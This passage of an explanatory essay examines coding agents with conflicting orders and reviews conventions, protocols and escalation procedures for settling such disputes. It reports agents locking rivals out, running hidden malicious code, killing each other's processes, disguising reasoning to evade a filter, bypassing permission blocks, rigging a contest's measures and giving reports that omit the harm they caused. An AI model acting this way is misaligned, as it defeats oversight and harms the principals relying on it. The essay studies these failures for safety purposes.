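| Unsettled | None of the above within four hours | Nobody could rely on the server staying in one language |

A good convention would normally prevent both force, which is a form of interference, and passivity, which is a form of withdrawal. But here at least two of the three requests had to fail. The agents could still limit the damage they did and leave the choice of language to somebody with the authority to make it.

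| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most runs ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unsettled after four hours |
| Sonnet 5 | More truces than any other model except Mythos 5 |
| Opus 4.8 | Most runs settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Most runs settled within two hours, some through a lockout that the agents later reversed |
| Mythos 5 | 98% of runs ended in a truce, some after a lockout that the agents later reversed |

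For Mythos 5, 98% means about 118 of the 120 runs. With that many runs, chance could shift the figure by only a few percentage points. However, the figure describes only how runs ended, not how the agents behaved before that. Suppose the Rust agent locks the others out after 20 minutes, restores their access after 90 and agrees to a truce after 100. The run counts as a truce, although two principals' agents could not work for 70 minutes.

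Anthropic concluded that its Mythos models weren't simply better than the others at handling conflicting goals, because they often locked out their rivals before resolving the conflict productively. A more capable agent can find a way to resolve a conflict, but it can also seize control sooner.

Anthropic suspects that two things help agents reach a truce. One is considering what the other agents want and how they will react. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do this and kept fighting in the name of their instructions. The other is being willing to stop and defer to a human when the situation is unclear, which may conflict with training agents to work for hours without help.

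The experiment didn't test these explanations, and there are others. For example, Anthropic may have trained its newer models to cooperate. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* shows that training can change how models treat each other. In a simulated business competition, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals after Anthropic had trained it for business tasks and to resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

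The newer models may also have suspected they were being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which covers the models' abilities and risks, reports that Mythos 5 was somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider that it might be in a test. Its behaviour didn't change dramatically when researchers tried to suppress this awareness, which counts against this explanation, but they did so in other tests, not in the three-language experiment.

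### Apologies and requests for a human

A truce became possible when agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. In many of the successful runs, they apologised in commit messages or text files for their malicious behaviour. They then removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly" by running a hidden program.

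The agents used the project's ordinary records to talk to each other. Agents in ParallACT often guessed the purpose of a change wrongly, and a commit message can state it. For example, if the Go agent writes that its user asked for Go, the Rust agent doesn't have to guess why its server keeps stopping.

Escalation, or asking for a human, suits this situation better than any other ending because it leaves all three requests open until somebody who knows the reasons behind them can choose. Asking before the sabotage began would have been better still. After step 2 in the simplified episode, the Rust agent already had a clue that it wasn't alone, since somebody had replaced its server with a working one in another language.

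Even if agents apologize, delete their programs and restore each other's accounts, people who needed the server during the fight have still lost that time. The cleanup also depends on each agent remembering everything it installed. If an agent misses a program that restarts itself, the conflict may resume after the truce.

### The performance contest

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents proposed and ran a tournament to see which language performed best. According to 송, all three agreed that the losers would stand down. In the case Anthropic describes, the Go and TypeScript agents conceded the codebase to the Rust agent and abandoned their users' instructions.

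The Rust agent had expected this. It reasoned that Rust would probably win such a contest and called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that would favour Rust but seem neutral enough for the others to accept. It warned in one of its notes against appearing to go "metric shopping", or choosing a measure because it gives the answer you want.

The choice of measure matters because each language has different strengths. These invented rankings show how the same three programs could produce three different winners:

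| Measure | Rust | Go | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests handled per second | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Time needed to rebuild the program after a change | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Number of the company's programmers who know the language | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

All three measures are objective, and anyone could check the results. Even so, a contest with accurate measurements can favour the agent that proposed it. The Go and TypeScript agents might have noticed this and suggested other measures, but then the agents would have been arguing about measures instead of the server. To settle that argument, they would need to know what the application was for and who would maintain it.

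*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a commentary on the experiment, argues that the truce succeeded but the delegation failed, because the agents' agreement dropped the requests of two of the three users. This is right, but any settlement would have left two requests unmet. The stronger objection is that the agents had no authority to choose which two. A user might have wanted TypeScript because the whole team knows it, for example. That could be a better reason than speed, but the contest gave it no weight.

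The contest did have advantages over a lockout. It ended the sabotage and produced useful information about the three versions. There would have been little wrong with the contest if the agents had sent the results to their principals and waited for a decision. The principals could then have considered the speeds and whatever the contest had left out, and chosen a language.

The losers also kept their promise, although nothing forced them to. The hawk-dove model wouldn't predict this of an agent that cared only about finishing its own task. Such an agent might agree to a contest, since some chance of winning is better than an endless fight, but after losing it would have good reason to start fighting again. The losers' compliance suggests that Mythos 5 agents treat an agreement as binding even when breaking it would help them carry out their instructions.

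That disposition can be useful or harmful, depending on what the agents agree to. Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, says developers face a difficulty because agents that pursue their assigned goals too eagerly may take extreme action against each other, while agents that readily give up their goals for a group's are easier to draw into collusion. Both problems arose to some degree in the contest. The agents stopped fighting by making a private bargain, and one hid its reasons for proposing the terms.

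### An accidental fight over shared resources

Anthropic says a behaviour it had seen in real-world deployment inspired the experiment, but doesn't identify the behaviour. One likely candidate is in the June system card, which uses the same phrase, "multiagent turf wars". Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic monitored most of the model's use inside the company, including test runs, and found one incident in which agents in the same workspace killed each other's processes.

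The agents were solving maths problems. A fault in the software that ran them sometimes started several in the same directory, where they shared files, tools and a limit on requests to a service. Many killed the agents they shared these resources with and tried to avoid being killed themselves. Some disguised their processes or launched decoys. Some also wrongly believed that a safety filter was reading their reasoning and killing them for using certain words, so they disguised their language.

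The goals in this case were compatible, because one agent solving its maths problem doesn't stop another from solving its own. Separate directories would have removed much of the conflict, though the agents would still have shared the request limit. The incident therefore shows that agents can sabotage each other even when an ordinary arrangement would let them all succeed. These agents ran on Mythos 5 too, so its 98% truce rate doesn't carry over to every situation.

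Both the incident and the experiment began with a misunderstanding. Nobody had told the agents that others were using the same resources. The maths agents thought a filter had done what other agents had done, and the migrating agents mistook the effects of conflicting instructions for malice.

Such incidents were very rare in the monitored traffic, rarer than behaviours that appeared in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). But most agents don't accidentally share a workspace, so the overall rate is a poor guide to what happens when they do. If 100 of a million completions came from agents that share a workspace, and 50 of those involved sabotage, the overall rate would be 0.005%, but the rate among completions from those agents would be 50%.

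### How far the results reach

Anthropic tested only its own models, and every episode used three copies of the same one. A truce requires all three agents to agree, so two Mythos 5 agents might fail to reach one with an Opus 4.6 agent, or might stand down and let it win. Companies will often run models from several developers together, but the experiment did not measure how often mixed groups reach a truce.

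The 120 episodes per model also repeated one scenario, in which three copies compete over the language of one server. They give a fairly precise estimate of how often Mythos 5 makes peace in that scenario, but not in a dispute over a timeout, a deleted file or a database. Agents may find it natural to hold a contest when they can measure the speed of three programs, and harder to arrange one when two principals want different things.

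Anthropic gave the agents conflicting goals and administrator rights. The commentary on the truce describes the experiment as closer to a stress test than to normal use, because these two conditions rarely occur together. It gives no data on how often they do, but it is right that the experiment shows what can happen once a conflict has begun, not how often conflicts begin. The commentary also notes that Anthropic published a blog post but no formal paper or code, so outside researchers can't easily repeat the work or check how Anthropic classified the runs.

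There is no human comparison either. In TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, the security specialist Jacob Krell says that a human developer in the same position would message a colleague and resolve the conflict over several days. That seems likely, but people usually know who their colleagues are. A fair comparison would give three programmers the same access and the same contradictory orders without telling them about each other.

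More tests of this kind would help. Anderson found only two sets of multi-agent evaluations in AI companies' system cards: the business competition and some basic tests of ability for Claude Opus 5. A developer that only tests agents working alone may miss the behaviour Anthropic observed, because those agents have no rival to misunderstand.

### Testing the conventions against the same set-up

Anthropic's account of the experiment mentions no locks, code owners, protected branches or merge queues. The table lists what each convention would probably have changed if Anthropic had added it and changed nothing else. The entries are inferences from how the mechanisms work, not experimental findings.

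| Convention | What it would probably have changed | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| Separate worktrees | Each agent could have finished its version in its own directory | Only one version could run as the live server |
| Advisory lock on the migration | Agents that respected it would have worked one at a time | The next holder could replace the finished version |
| Required approval by a code owner | A person would have had to approve each version before it merged | Agents could still have changed the server directly |
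| Protected branch with required tests | Broken versions would have stayed out of the main branch | Agents could still have changed the server directly |
| Merge queue | The queue would have tested each version with those ahead of it | All three versions could pass and replace each other |
| Written rule to stop and ask | Agents that obeyed would have stopped before the sabotage | Somebody would still have had to choose a language |

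In the compiler project that Anthropic described, an agent that found a task locked could pick another, but each migrating agent had only one task. If the Rust agent held the lock, the other two could wait, withdraw or ignore it. If they waited, one of them would still replace the Rust server later.

Git would have recorded surprisingly little of the dispute. Suppose each agent deletes the Python files, adds a folder with its own version and changes one line in a settings file:

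| Branch | Line that says which program to start |
|---|---|
| Original | `start: python-server` |
| Rust agent's | `start: rust-server` |
| Go agent's | `start: go-server` |

Git can merge the deletions because both agents deleted the same files, and the new folders because their names differ. It reports a textual conflict only in the settings file, so the choice of which language the company will use for years looks like a disagreement over one line, much like the choice between a timeout of 60 and one of 10.

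Like the timeout, a merge queue would have made the contest orderly without ending it. If the tests check only the server's answers, a correct version passes in any language. With 20-minute tests, the server could change language 12 times in four hours, and each agent would win four times. Users would have a working server throughout, which is better than the fight that the Mythos Preview agent feared, but each principal would get what they asked for only 20 minutes at a time.

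Required approval by a code owner would have done more, because it brings in a person before anything merges. If Ana owned the backend, she would receive three pull requests, each rewriting the same Python program in a different language. She would probably notice that they conflicted, but she could miss it if they arrived days apart and she judged each one separately, approving Rust on Monday and Go on Thursday.

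A written rule might have had the largest effect for the least effort, since the sabotage began with the agents' false belief that they were under attack. One sentence could tell each agent that others may be working on the same server under different instructions, and that it should ask a human if those instructions conflict. Agents often ignore written rules, and those in ParallACT gained little on colliding tasks from knowing that another agent existed. But the ParallACT agents had to write code that fitted together, whereas these agents needed only to drop a false belief.

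### Without administrator rights

In the table, both code owners and protected branches leave the same gap, because the agents could change the live server without merging anything. Closing it takes several restrictions together:

- Agents have no administrator rights on the server and can't log in to it.
- A separate program starts the server from the protected main branch, so merging is the only route to production.
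- Agents can't change the branch's settings or use an account that is exempt from them.
- Each agent has its own account.

Agents then couldn't carry out most of the sabotage that Anthropic observed. An agent couldn't disable another's account or revoke its access, because only an administrator can do that. It also couldn't kill the other agents' processes on the server. It could still put disguised malicious code in a pull request, but the code would have to get past the tests and the reviewer.

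Separate accounts matter because an ordinary account can usually stop any process that runs under it, so agents that share an account on the same machine can kill each other's processes without administrator rights. Several of the security specialists TechRadar consulted recommend giving each agent its own identity and only the access its task requires. One of them, Kevin Surace, adds that agents should never be able to expand their own permissions or disable another identity.

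Agents sometimes try to get around restrictions. The June system card describes a Mythos 5 agent that bypassed a block on commands such as Git. Another lacked permission to edit the files its task required, so it planted a script meant to grant it access later and told the user what it had done. In another case from the card, Claude tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. Anthropic saw attempts to circumvent restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, but an agent that keeps losing to a rival may have more reason to try than one working alone.

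Even perfect restrictions would leave the three agents with incompatible goals. They could race to merge first, submit changes that undo each other's work, or object to each other's pull requests. They could also hold the same performance contest and abandon the same two users' instructions, since that requires no special access. The restrictions would protect the server and the agents' accounts, but unless a person chose the language, the fastest agent, the most persistent one or the best negotiator would still choose it.

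### An experiment nobody has run

No published study appears to have repeated the three-language experiment with and without these restrictions. ParallACT doesn't test this either, because Mediratta and colleagues assume that the final repository should satisfy both users. The nearest evidence comes from the LeaseGuard study, in which no running task broke once software recorded who owned each resource and refused harmful actions by others. This result supports the expectation that permissions would stop most of the sabotage, but the study didn't examine how agents would settle a lasting disagreement.

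A direct test could compare four groups of agents on the same Python backend, varying whether they have administrator rights and whether they can change the server directly or only through a protected branch. The researchers should record the final outcome, the number of sabotage attempts (including failed ones), how long the server was unavailable, and whether anyone told the principals whose requests had failed.

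Counting failed lockout attempts would show whether the restrictions had changed the agents' behaviour or only limited its effects. If lockouts stopped but agents kept attempting them, the conflict could return as soon as somebody gave them wider access. If the attempts stopped too, perhaps because agents that couldn't win by force started talking sooner, the restrictions would have changed the agents' behaviour as well as protecting the server.

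## Who decides when the people behind the agents disagree?

Locks and merge queues put changes in order, but they don't rank the goals behind those changes, so two agents with conflicting goals can keep reversing each other's changes to a timeout setting. To end the dispute, somebody has to decide which goal matters more. Software can stop the agents, alert the right people and record their decision, but it can't give anyone the authority to make it.

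### Five ways to rank goals

| Method | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A common superior decides | A person with authority over both principals who knows about the dispute | There may be no such person, or they may answer too late |
| People set priorities in advance | A ranking of people or types of work | Two requests may rank equally, or a trivial one may outrank an urgent one |
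| A named arbiter decides | Both principals' consent and their reasons | The arbiter may misunderstand the reasons or favour one side |
| The agents negotiate | Agents that know why their principals want something and how much they may concede | A principal may lose a request without being asked |
| The agents escalate to their principals | A way to reach both people and make the agents wait | The principals may answer slowly or continue to disagree |

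If the people behind the agents share a manager, the simplest solution is to let that manager decide. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) describes a protocol for cases where they don't, such as two organisations' agents drafting a contract. Its main coding example is less clear-cut, because the agents work for two engineers on the same team, who presumably have a manager who could settle a dispute if someone reported it.

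Setting priorities in advance is faster. In *Harness-MU* (2026), a system for agents that serve several users, each user has a fixed level of authority. The agent follows the highest-ranked user and meets a lower-ranked user's request only as far as it is compatible with the higher-ranked user's. If two users want a text to end with different phrases, the agent uses the higher-ranked user's phrase. This is predictable, but because it ranks people instead of requests, a director's vague preference for a 10-second timeout would override a junior programmer's evidence that uploads take 60 seconds.

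More rules can break ties, sometimes arbitrarily. *S5-SHB Agent* (2026) describes a smart home in which a safety agent always wins. In other disputes, a language model picks the winner. If that fails, the system compares the agents' scores, which depend partly on how often it has accepted their commands, so past winners are more likely to win again.

A language model can also be a poor arbiter because it may choose a side without mentioning the conflict. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and medium-sized models pairs of opposing roles with equal authority, such as risk-seeking and risk-averse. When asked directly whether the roles were compatible, the models pointed out the conflict in 96% of answers. When given an ordinary task, they didn't mention it in half of their answers. They followed only one role in 45% of answers and refused in 2%. Of the answers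 that looked like compromises, 35% leaned towards one role.

These were roles in a single prompt rather than code requests from two people, and stronger models may do better. Still, it seems sensible to require an arbitrating model to state the conflict and both sides' reasons before it chooses.

According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), software that escalates a decision has to suspend the agent, register the decision as pending, notify whoever must make it, and resume the agent when the answer arrives. Without that last step, a principal might answer a question after the agent that asked it has shut down.

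### A protocol for agents with different principals

MPAC, released in April 2026, combines several of these methods. Agents send messages to a program called the coordinator, and a dispute goes roughly like this:

1. Each agent announces what it plans to do and which files it will change.
2. If two plans overlap, the coordinator sends both agents a conflict report.
3. Each agent states its position and can accept or dispute the other's claim.
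4. If they can't agree, an agent can escalate the conflict to an arbiter.
5. If nobody resolves the conflict in time, the coordinator freezes the disputed files and rejects further changes to them.

The coordinator also checks who is allowed to settle a dispute, so an agent can't appoint itself arbiter.

Qian and colleagues tested this with two Claude agents working on a small web application. Alice's agent planned to fix a security bug in the check for expired logins, which meant changing `auth.py` and `auth_middleware.py`. Bob's agent planned to remove duplicated code from those two files and a third. The coordinator reported the overlap before either agent changed anything.

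Alice's agent argued that the security fix should go first, and Bob's agent agreed at once that its work could wait. After Alice's agent finished, Bob's tried to save changes based on the old files, and the coordinator rejected them. Bob's agent then read the new files, redid its work and saved it.

The example shows MPAC preventing an accidental overwrite, but it doesn't test incompatible goals. Both requests could succeed, one agent had an obviously more urgent task, and the other yielded readily. In another demonstration, agents for three family members planned a trip. Dad's agent proposed camping on the second and third days, while Mom's proposed a small hotel on the second. They agreed on one night of each, but that kind of compromise isn't possible when the choice can't be divided, such as which language to write a server in.

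The researchers also tested escalation. Two agents disputed an overlap, and a third Claude agent, told to act as a judge, made a binding decision. The test shows that the messages work, but not whether the losing principal would accept the decision, or whether the losing agent would obey it if it could still reach the disputed files by another route.

MPAC might have prevented the fight over the three-language migration if each agent had announced that it would replace the live server. But the coordinator compares only what agents declare. If one agent had declared a new folder for Rust and another a new folder for Go, the coordinator would have found no overlap. Qian and colleagues also assume that the coordinator behaves properly. Two rival companies would have to agree on who runs it, because whoever runs it could influence every decision.

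### Keeping a record of what people decided

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that people make these decisions and keep them in a "governable consensus layer", a versioned record of what a project has committed to, with links to the code, the tests and the person who approved each commitment. By consensus they mean whatever authorised people currently accept, even if others disagree.

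In their main example, someone tells several agents to "make long-running tools asynchronous without breaking existing assistants". One agent makes the tools return a job number that a program can use to fetch the result later. Another changes how programmers call the tools, but callers still have to wait. A third expects the tools to send a message when they finish. Each change passes its own tests, but the changes don't work together.

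Under the proposal, the agents would present these interpretations before writing any code. A person would choose the job number, for example, and decide how long to support older programs. If a later agent tried to bring back messages, a reviewer could see that somebody had already rejected them, and why.

This example and the other one in the paper are hypothetical, and the proposal assumes that the project already knows who may decide. In August, Wang and colleagues gave ten experienced researchers and programmers a working version of the review tool for three days. The participants said it helped them understand agents' changes more quickly. In a separate test, they reviewed two cases in each of three formats, and almost all their answers were right in every format. The study therefore can't show whether the record leads to better decisions, and it didn't test disputes between principals.

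### Wikipedia's limit on reversals

On Wikipedia, people and automated programs called bots have long undone each other's work. Under the site's three-revert rule, an editor may not undo other editors' work on the same page more than three times in 24 hours. Being right is no defence under the edit warring policy, and an editor who breaks the rule usually loses editing access for a day. Some reversals, such as removing obvious vandalism, don't count.

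A coding project could use a similar limit. Suppose each principal's agents may reverse changes to a setting three times a day, and agent A sets the timeout to 60:

| Reversals so far | Latest change | Timeout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A sets the timeout | 60 |
| 1 | B's first reversal | 10 |
| 2 | A's first reversal | 60 |
| 3 | B's second reversal | 10 |
| 4 | A's second reversal | 60 |
| 5 | B's third reversal | 10 |
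| 6 | A's third reversal | 60 |

Both agents have now reached the limit, so the timeout stays at 60 for the rest of the day. A's value remains only because A went first. The limit ends the cycle without resolving the disagreement, and the agents could start again the next day.

Wikipedia tries to prevent this by treating the limit as a warning, not an allowance. Editors who disagree should stop reversing each other's changes and discuss them, then ask for outside opinions if they can't agree. A coding project could likewise freeze the setting and notify both principals once their agents reach the limit. It should also count reversals by principal, as Wikipedia counts them by person rather than by account. Otherwise, a principal could get three more reversals by starting another agent.

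### Did Wikipedia's bots really fight?

*Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) studied 13 language editions of Wikipedia between 2001 and 2010. Bots on the English edition undid other bots' edits an average of 105 times each, compared with 3 times for human editors. But bots also made far more edits than people, and a smaller share of their edits were reversals. Some exchanges lasted for years. The researchers suggested that the bots' owners had no formal way to coordinate. They believed that most of the conflict had ended by publication, because Wikipedia had changed how it stored links between languages.

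Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, replied that most of these reversals were routine work. In one case, people kept changing the dash in the title of an article about relations between Japan and the United States. After each change, a bot updated a page that sends readers to the article. When people restored an earlier title, a second bot restored the earlier link. This counted as one bot undoing another's edit, even though both were doing the same job correctly. Geiger and Halfaker estimated that about 0.5% of the reversals, and at most 4%, were genuine conflicts between bots.

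If people change their minds about a version number, software that counts reversals between coding agents could wrongly report that the two agents carrying out their decisions are fighting.

Some of the bots' conflicts were real. A bug made CyberBot II damage references that AnomieBOT then repaired, and the two reversed each other's edits to one page 41 times in four days. A limit of three reversals a day would have stopped them quickly. Mathbot and FrescoBot had a conflict over how to write links that lasted two and a half years, but the limit wouldn't have stopped it because FrescoBot ran only every month or two. To catch slow conflicts, a project also needs to count reversals over longer periods.

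Another dispute involving Mathbot came from a disagreement between developers, not just a programming error. Mathbot's index of mathematics pages linked to a type of page that Wikipedia's guidelines discourage linking to. Other bots corrected the links, and Mathbot put them back. Its developer wanted the links because they helped mathematicians coordinate their work, while the other bots' developers wanted to follow the guidelines.

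After two months and 17,500 words of debate, the editors agreed that Mathbot would follow the guidelines in the public lists and keep separate lists for the mathematicians. They reconciled goals that had looked incompatible by asking what the lists were for, which the bots had no way to do.

Geiger and Halfaker examined conflicts between Wikipedia bots and found that people had already noticed and resolved every genuine one. Wikipedia makes this easier by requiring a committee to approve each bot's task before it edits articles. Bot owners must answer complaints, and any administrator can temporarily block a bot that malfunctions. These rules would be useful for coding agents too, but agents can change so much code in an hour that people may notice a conflict too late.

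### Should agents settle disputes themselves?

The best argument for letting agents decide is speed. Qian and colleagues had three agents review one large change, first one after another with human mediation and then in parallel through MPAC. Total time fell from 132 seconds to 27, mostly because the agents spent less time waiting. Few people would answer a question within 27 seconds. However, they ran the comparison only once, and the agents shared a goal, so it provides little evidence about serious disputes.

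People may also get too many questions. If 2% of the 876 pull requests in Anthropic's game experiment with Sonnet 4.6 had needed a decision from principals, they would have had to make about 18 decisions in twelve hours. With many more agents, people might start approving whatever came first, which would be no better than letting the agents choose.

The main argument against letting the agents decide is that they can give up a request without asking the person who made it, as the losers of the performance contest did. They may also overlook the most important reasons. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents showed which was right. After a discussion, groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other models. A single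 agent with all the facts was nearly always right. A principal's reason for wanting Go, such as a plan to hire Go programmers, could easily be a fact that only one agent knows.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, rejects negotiation because people can't audit the result. It settles conflicts only by rules set in advance or by escalation. Keeping the agents' messages would partly answer this objection, but they may not reveal an agent's real reasons for proposing a deal.

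A deal can also make agents harder to correct. Anderson cites research showing that a group of agents can resist correction even when each one would accept it alone. Suppose the Go agent has promised to stand down and its principal then tells it to continue. The agent must either disobey its principal or break its promise, and breaking it may restart the fight.

It therefore seems reasonable for agents to decide how to meet both requests, including who goes first, and for people to make any choice that sacrifices a request. Principals can give the agents more freedom in advance, for example by saying that any timeout from 10 to 60 is acceptable. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that agents shouldn't be able to negotiate away the rules about when to stop, when to ask a human and what counts as finished. Otherwise, they could agree to count a sacrificed request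 as finished.

### When is it right to withdraw?

An agent is right to withdraw if continuing would damage someone else's work or exceed its authority, as long as it promptly tells its principal. According to Xie and colleagues, an agent that finds another task in its way should first try to finish its own task without affecting the other. If it can't, it should explain the conflict and the likely consequences, and let the user decide.

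*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) includes a formal way for an agent to abstain. The agent declares that it is abstaining and gives a reason, such as conflicting policies or a limit on its authority. The system records the declaration and passes the question to a suitable person or group. The request stays open because someone else has to deal with it.

An agent that stops work without telling its principal fails them, even if stopping was the right decision. Suppose Noah's agent finds another agent migrating the same server and abandons its own Go version. If it tells Noah, he can talk to the other principal, change his request or appeal to a manager. If it ends its session without telling him, or reports that the Go version "is ready" without saying that nobody will use it, Noah may spend weeks planning around a migration that won't happen.

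A principal also needs to know when their agent has finished its task by breaking someone else's. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, 31.9% of the agents that did this, or about one in seven of all runs, mentioned neither the conflict nor what they had done about it. One agent needed a meeting room for eight people, so it cancelled another team's regular meeting and reported only that it had booked the room. Its user therefore had no reason to apologise to the other team or look for a different room.

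Withdrawing isn't always justified, though, even when the agent reports it. An agent that stops whenever somebody else is editing the same file will fail to meet many requests that a better design could have satisfied. CHAP treats frequent abstentions as a sign that agents may lack tools or information, or that their rules are unclear or too strict.

### A procedure for two clashing migration orders

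Suppose Maya tells her agent to migrate a Python server to Rust, and Noah tells his to migrate it to Go. Both of them report to Olga. A good procedure would have five steps:

1. **Detect the conflict.** Before changing anything, each agent announces that it plans to replace the live server. The announcement has to name the server as well as the files, because the two new versions may be in different folders.
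2. **Freeze the disputed part.** The Python server keeps running. Neither agent may replace it or change the setting that says which program to start. They may continue working on their own branches if their principals accept that one version will probably go to waste.
3. **Notify both principals.** Maya and Noah get the same message. It contains both requests word for word, says that only one version can run, and gives a deadline.
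4. **Decide.** Maya and Noah explain their reasons and look for a solution that suits both. The agents can run tests, but people choose what to measure. If the two principals can't agree by the deadline, Olga decides.
5. **Record the decision.** The project saves the choice, the reasons, the name of whoever decided and the conditions for reconsidering it. Both agents get new instructions.

Existing tools support parts of this procedure. MPAC is still a draft, so most teams would have to rely on Git and the site that hosts their code.

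| Step | Existing support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Partial: MPAC compares announced plans, and Git reports textual conflicts during a merge | Recognising that the goals are incompatible |
| Freeze | Partial: GitHub can block changes to chosen files in private repositories, and MPAC can freeze disputed files | Protection for the live server, unless agents can change it only by merging |
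| Notify | Partial: GitHub alerts code owners, and GitLab links many agents to the people who started them | An automatic message to both principals about the same conflict |
| Decide | Partial: required approvals and MPAC's checks limit who can decide | The decision itself, which people have to make |
| Record | Mostly: pull requests preserve the discussion, the code and the approval | A reliable way to show the decision to later agents |

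The freeze needs a deadline because, while it lasts, anyone who prefers Python gets what they want and has a reason to delay. CHAP lets an agent attach a default answer to a question in case nobody replies in time. Here the default should be to keep Python and pass the question to Olga, since automatically choosing Rust or Go would let one principal win because the other was away. If Maya and Noah worked for different companies and had no common superior, they would need to name an arbiter before their agents started work.

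The record has to reach agents that start work months later. Wang and colleagues judge that Git with automated tests and approval rules usually tracks evidence and authority, but only partly tracks a project's commitments from one version to the next. If Olga chooses Go, the team could write her decision in the instruction file that every agent reads. It could also add a test that fails if the settings start any server other than the Go one, and require Olga's approval to change that test. Maya's agent then couldn't accidentally merge a switch back to Rust, but Maya could still ask Olga to reconsider if she found a new reason to prefer it.
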